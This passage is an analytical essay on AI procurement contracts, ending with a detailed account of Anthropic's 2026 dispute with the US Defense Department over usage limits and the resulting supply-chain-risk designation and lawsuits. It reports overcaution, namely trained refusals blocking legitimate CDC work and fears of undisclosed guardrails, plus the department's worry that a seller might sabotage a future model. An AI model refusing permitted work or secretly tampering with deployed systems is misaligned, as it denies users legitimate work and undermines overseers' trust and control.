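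Donated software can avoid scrutiny altogether. In 2018 the public learned that police in New Orleans had been using predictive software from Palantir, a data analysis company, to decide where to send officers. Because Palantir had donated the software, the city's usual checks did not apply, and key council members did not know about the arrangement. A low price can also reduce scrutiny. Many governments would let staff sign a contract as small as Yakima County's for Cybercheck without inviting bids.

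When cities did negotiate, they often had little influence. Some sellers cited trade secrecy to avoid basic questions about how well a system performed or what data they had trained it on. Others left review and oversight to the city. A small city that insists on a source code clause may lose the seller, which has hundreds of other customers. The Open Contracting Partnership, a nonprofit that works on public purchasing, warns in *Contract clauses* that unrealistic demands on transparency and accuracy can prolong negotiations or cause them to fail.

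A city with a contractual right to audit an AI system may have nobody to do the audit. Employees told Johnson and colleagues that they felt unprepared to assess the risks of AI or interpret sellers' performance figures. They were also short of time, and coworkers who wanted a product saw the review as an obstacle. Some cities send every software purchase through their IT staff, while others let police, fire and school departments buy for themselves. San José, which launched the GovAI Coalition, reviews only the riskier purchases in depth, and Kim and Kesari note that it does so with existing staff.

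More than four in five of the state contracts in EPIC's collection came through NASPO ValuePoint, the cooperative purchasing programme of the states' procurement officials. In a cooperative purchase, one state holds the competition and agrees the terms, and other governments adopt the contract, a practice known as piggybacking. This saves small agencies time and gives them a larger buyer's bargaining power. But if the first state fails to ask for access to logs, dozens of others go without it.

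Better terms could spread the same way. Pavilion's *GovAI Coalition Contract Hub* is meant to give agencies a shared collection of AI contracts to copy or piggyback on. The coalition has grown to more than 3,000 members in 900 government agencies, according to Kim and Kesari, and it does not let sellers sit on its procurement committee.

Long contracts make a poor start hard to correct. Kim and Kesari found that agencies often react to a failed system by signing a longer contract with a more established company. They propose shorter contracts and a rule of "no test, no renewal", with an updated FactSheet as a condition of each renewal. The FactSheet requirement may disappoint, because sellers already answered guardedly when Kuehnert and colleagues studied the form, and turning the answers into contractual promises could make them even vaguer. An agency would learn more by requiring a few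 measured error rates.

### Rights that the agency may never use

Even a contract with all seven terms gives the rights to the agency. The EU clauses entitle the agency to audit the system and publish the conclusions, but it may choose to do neither. An optional clause requires the supplier to provide source code when the agency requests it. In Canada, the government has the right to test software for a court case in which it may be the opposing party.

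An agency may have good reasons not to use its contract rights. An audit costs money, and a bad result can reopen thousands of past decisions. A prosecutor who learns that a program is unreliable may have to tell every defendant convicted with its results. Minnesota claimed ownership of part of the code for its breath tests but still opposed drivers who asked to see it, until judges threatened to throw out the test evidence.

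Canada partly solves this problem by giving departments duties as well as rights. For all but the lowest-impact systems, a department must consult outside experts and publish their review, or a plain-language summary, before launch. It can instead publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. It must also tell people how they can appeal. But the directive leaves enforcement to the Treasury Board, which can impose consequences on the department or its staff. The person acted upon has to rely on ordinary appeals and lawsuits.

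Sanchez-Graells proposes that an independent authority approve AI purchases and certify the standards behind them. This would help agencies that lack expertise, and an outside body would have less reason to protect a system that an agency has already bought. The authority would still be deciding on behalf of the people the system affects.

A contract can instead give rights to someone who did not sign it. American courts usually presume that members of the public cannot sue over a government contract merely because they would benefit from it. In 2011 the US Supreme Court held that public clinics could not sue drug companies for breaking price agreements with the federal government, although the agreements existed to give such clinics lower prices. The contract therefore has to say clearly that outsiders can enforce it. The European Commission's standard clauses for sending personal data abroad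 let the people whose data is sent enforce many of the terms against both the sender and the recipient, but its AI clauses contain no similar term.

For the person acted upon to enforce a term in practice, the contract would need to:

- name the people whom the system judges as beneficiaries of particular terms, and stop the agency from waiving those terms without them;
- require the agency to tell them that it used the system, and which version;
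- make the seller answer claims in the courts where they live;
- set a fixed payment for a wrong result, or cover legal fees, since few lawyers would take a case over a few thousand dollars.

The notice and access terms matter as much as the right to sue, because they could help people detect enough errors to give the seller a reason to test. In the invented example, damages covering the victim's loss gave the seller that reason when people detected one error in two, but not when they detected one in ten.

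The same example shows why agencies don't offer this right. The seller will try to add the cost of testing to its price, and that cost is ten times what the testing saves the agency. An agency that cares mainly about its budget will refuse, so a legislature would probably have to require the term and pay for it.

The most serious objection is that fewer companies might bid. In Michigan, even $1,000 for each wrong finding would have taken most of what the state paid FAST. A small company might be unable to insure against a bill like that, and would not bid. Large contractors could afford the risk, so the term might leave agencies with fewer and more expensive suppliers. A cap on total payments would reduce this danger, but it would also weaken the incentive in the cases where a program harms the most people.

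Sellers could also object to paying for their customers' mistakes. Excluding errors that come from the agency's own rules would have excluded many of Michigan's errors, though it sounds fair. The affected person could instead claim from either the agency or the seller, and the two could divide the cost in their contract. She would not then need to prove which of them had caused the error, a question that took up years of the *Cahoo* litigation.

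Sellers would resist a right of access alone much less. It would require them to let an expert for the defendant or claimant test the version that produced the result, under a protective order, and to supply the logs. STRmix's developers already open their code to defence experts on confidential terms, and Cybergenetics lets them run TrueAllele, so the cost cannot be prohibitive. Thousands of separate requests would be a burden, but the contract could provide for one expert review that everyone could use, as New Jersey's highest court ordered for the Alcotest. If the states put this term into their cooperative contracts, a seller that refused it would risk losing dozens of government customers at once, which few could afford.

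## Anthropic and the US Defense Department: limits on use set by the seller

Model contract clauses are meant to make sellers protect people who have no part in the purchase, but in early 2026 a seller, Anthropic, tried to make its buyer protect them. The company would not let the US Defense Department use its Claude AI models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved. The department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic refused to drop these limits, the department declared the company a risk to national security.

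### What the contract ruled out

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the company limits misuse of its models in three ways:

- It trains them to follow human values and intentions.
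- In the commercial product, other software looks for harmful use as it happens and can sometimes step in. In Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, this software only records risk scores for prompts. It cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.
- Customers agree to a usage policy, which lists things they may not do with the model.

Anthropic's usage policy for the department was looser than its policy for ordinary customers. It allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. While those terms were in force, the department gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months.

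In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), and pointed out that one threat treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential.

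### The penalties

Shortly before the deadline, President Trump used social media to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments that relied on it six months to do so. Hegseth then announced the supply chain designation and barred every company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Earlier that month, a senior official had promised to make the company "pay a price", according to Scientific American.

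The department formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes in early March. One of them defines such a risk as the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" a national security system or otherwise subvert it. Amodei said the government had never before applied the label to an American company. The formal designation was narrower than Hegseth's post. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei read the designation as covering only the use of Claude in work on the department's own contracts.

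The only analysis behind the designation was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating the contract. On 2 March he wrote that Anthropic had become an "unacceptable national security threat". Two days later he emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and said, "I think we are very close here."

### Two lawsuits, two results

Anthropic sued in two courts because the statutes provide different routes for challenges. The California case went to Rita Lin, also the judge in the Workday lawsuit. She temporarily blocked the government's actions on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it publicly, had given the company no chance to respond, and had no evidence that the company met the statute's definition. She rejected the claim that Trump had exceeded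 his constitutional powers.

By then the department had stopped arguing that Anthropic could alter or switch off a model in use. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and that Hegseth had no legal basis for his ban on contractors. Its remaining concern was that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version. Lin answered that the department tests each new model and decides when to install it.

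The other case went to the federal appeals court in Washington, which upheld the designation under the second statute on 25 September by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that weighing the risks of new technology was the defense secretary's job. At the hearing in May he had worried that Claude might not work as the government wanted, and Judge Neomi Rao had called it "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, had called the designation "a spectacular overreach".

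Tests can't fully predict how a large AI model will behave, so Katsas and Rao had a point, but the same is true of the models that will replace Claude. The difference was that the department no longer trusted Anthropic. A customer may reasonably trust a supplier less after a public quarrel over how to use the product, but that is far from evidence of sabotage.

Because the rulings concern different statutes, both can stand for now. The department may keep Anthropic out of its contracts, but it can't stop its contractors from dealing with the company on other work, and the government-wide ban is blocked. Lin's ruling did not require the department to use Claude, and a government lawyer said the department planned to finish removing Anthropic's products by 30 September (Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic*). Other federal agencies still use the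 company's models, according to TechSpot. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington appeals court to rehear its case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as open in mid-November.

### Who should decide what is allowed

The department has a serious argument that doesn't depend on fears of sabotage. The armed forces already answer to statutes, courts, Congress and an elected president. During the negotiations, a Pentagon official replied to the proposed limits by saying that the military only issues lawful orders, according to JURIST's *US District Judge blocks government ban on Anthropic AI*. If suppliers can add their own rules, some limits on the military will come from executives whom voters cannot remove. Many people would welcome Anthropic's two limits, but another company might refuse to let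 its model help with an operation that Congress had authorised.

Michael also objected to how exceptions would work. He said Anthropic's leaders had told the department at a December 2025 meeting to call the company in real time if it needed an exception. A commander in a crisis could hardly wait for a supplier's answer. Amodei has denied wanting any part in operational decisions. Approving exceptions by phone would give the company a part in them, while an exclusion fixed in advance does not.

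Amodei argues that surveillance law has fallen behind the technology, so a use can be lawful only because legislators did not foresee it. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but AI can combine them into a picture of a person's whole life, for millions of people.

He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but said today's models were not reliable enough to control them and would put soldiers and civilians at risk. He had offered to work with the department to improve their reliability, but it had not accepted.

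The argument about weapons is stronger than the one about surveillance, since a maker usually knows its product's failures better than a customer does. The developer of COMPAS had not designed it for sentencing, yet Wisconsin's judges used it for that. The argument about surveillance concerns what the law ought to be. An AI company has no special authority on that, but it doesn't need any to decline a sale. Amodei said the choice of supplier was the department's to make and offered to help it switch. The department could have ended the contract without designating the company.

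### What rivals and other agencies accepted

Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced its own deal with the department within hours of the break. Hegseth's January order applied to every AI contract, so OpenAI presumably accepted the "any lawful use" term. Its agreement reportedly also included a "safety layer". Amodei dismissed this as "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo, and later apologised for the memo's tone. He runs a competitor, so his opinion should carry somewhat less weight. If it worked, a check inside the product could protect outsiders better than a contract clause that Anthropic could not enforce.

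For a few months it looked as though civilian agencies might make the same demand. In March, a week after the break with Anthropic, the General Services Administration published a draft AI clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). It would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use a system "for any lawful Government purpose" and overridden conflicting commercial terms. The law firm Baker Botts gave the example of a 200-person company that sells a document-analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company would have had to certify that the AI company supplying its model also complied, though it had no power to negotiate that supplier's terms.

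The draft also barred systems from refusing requests because of the seller's own discretionary policies. Another law firm, Jenner & Block, explains that a revised version, published on 17 June, dropped both the broad licence and the bar on refusals. Under it, the government could use a system only for the purposes in the contract, and could demand only the features that the seller offers commercially. A seller could keep its ordinary limits, at least where they don't conflict with the work it has agreed to do. The revision was also a proposal, and would bind contractors only if the agency made it final (Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026)).

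### Who would notice a breach

Anthropic cannot see the department's prompts, and a person whose movements the department had pieced together with Claude would be unlikely to find out. The department's own staff and its other contractors might know, but they have little reason to tell the company.

An Anthropic executive, talking with another of the Defense Department's software suppliers, questioned how the military had used Claude in an operation. Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to that use, but Michael still cited the questioning in his memo as a sign of hostility. A supplier in Anthropic's position can lose its contract by checking whether the customer has kept to the terms.

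Even someone who read the prompts might not recognise a breach. Suppose an agency buys location records for 50 million phones and asks Claude to list everyone who visited any of 20 mosques. Most people would call that mass surveillance. If the agency instead asked about 300 named suspects and the people they met, whether that counted would depend on the definition of mass surveillance, and the agency would probably use its own.

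The department's inspector general or a committee of Congress could review Claude Gov's risk scores without giving Anthropic any say over operations. That would address much of the department's objection to private oversight, though the scores would need to detect these two uses well.

### Who could enforce the limits

If Anthropic learned of a breach, it could go to court or decline to supply its next model. It could not withdraw the model already in use, because it cannot change or shut down a model installed on the department's systems. People under surveillance, like most outsiders to a government contract, probably could not enforce its terms.

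A model trained to refuse certain uses would limit them even if nobody noticed the misuse. Trained refusals are effective, but they can also block legitimate work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency's suppliers to fix the problem. Trained refusals are also the limits the Defense Department most distrusts. At a hearing in July, its lawyers said they feared undisclosed guardrails that reflect the company's private morality, according to Lawfare, a publication on national security law. Requiring the seller to list every trained refusal would reduce that fear, since the department could test for them before accepting the model.

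Sellers more often let customers control such limits, as Axon does with Draft One's default block on felony and arrest reports. This keeps customers happy, but a limit that the police can switch off does not protect people under arrest.

### What the company lost, and what its rivals undid

Anthropic told the court that the full set of penalties could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would be ten times the maximum value of its two-year agreement. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with doubts, and one partner switched to a rival's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

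These figures come from the company and assume that Hegseth's ban on contractors took full effect, which the injunction prevented after a month. Government lawyers cited press reports that Anthropic's revenue grew in the spring, but Lin gave this little weight because the injunction was already protecting the company. A smaller seller might not have survived the wait for a ruling, and trade associations told the court that their members feared similar treatment. Anthropic faced a large penalty for trying to prevent a misuse, whereas sellers in the earlier cases paid little for their products' errors.

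The department says it does not intend to use Claude for either excluded purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If that is true, the limits would have hardly restricted the department and would have protected few people in the near term. If its plans change, it can use a rival's model. For surveillance, the switch would probably remove almost all of the protection, because sorting through purchased records does not require the best model. For weapons, the result could be worse than having no limit if the department replaced Claude with a less reliable system.

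Anthropic's refusal had some benefits. Replacing Claude took the department months, and the dispute drew public attention to uses that might otherwise have been settled in private emails. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, which suggests their own companies could face pressure from staff. But one company can't maintain a limit that its competitors are free to drop. Amodei noted that members of Congress from both parties object to the purchase of Americans' records without a warrant. A law against such purchases would bind the department whichever company supplied the model, and it would meet the department's main objection because elected representatives would have written it.
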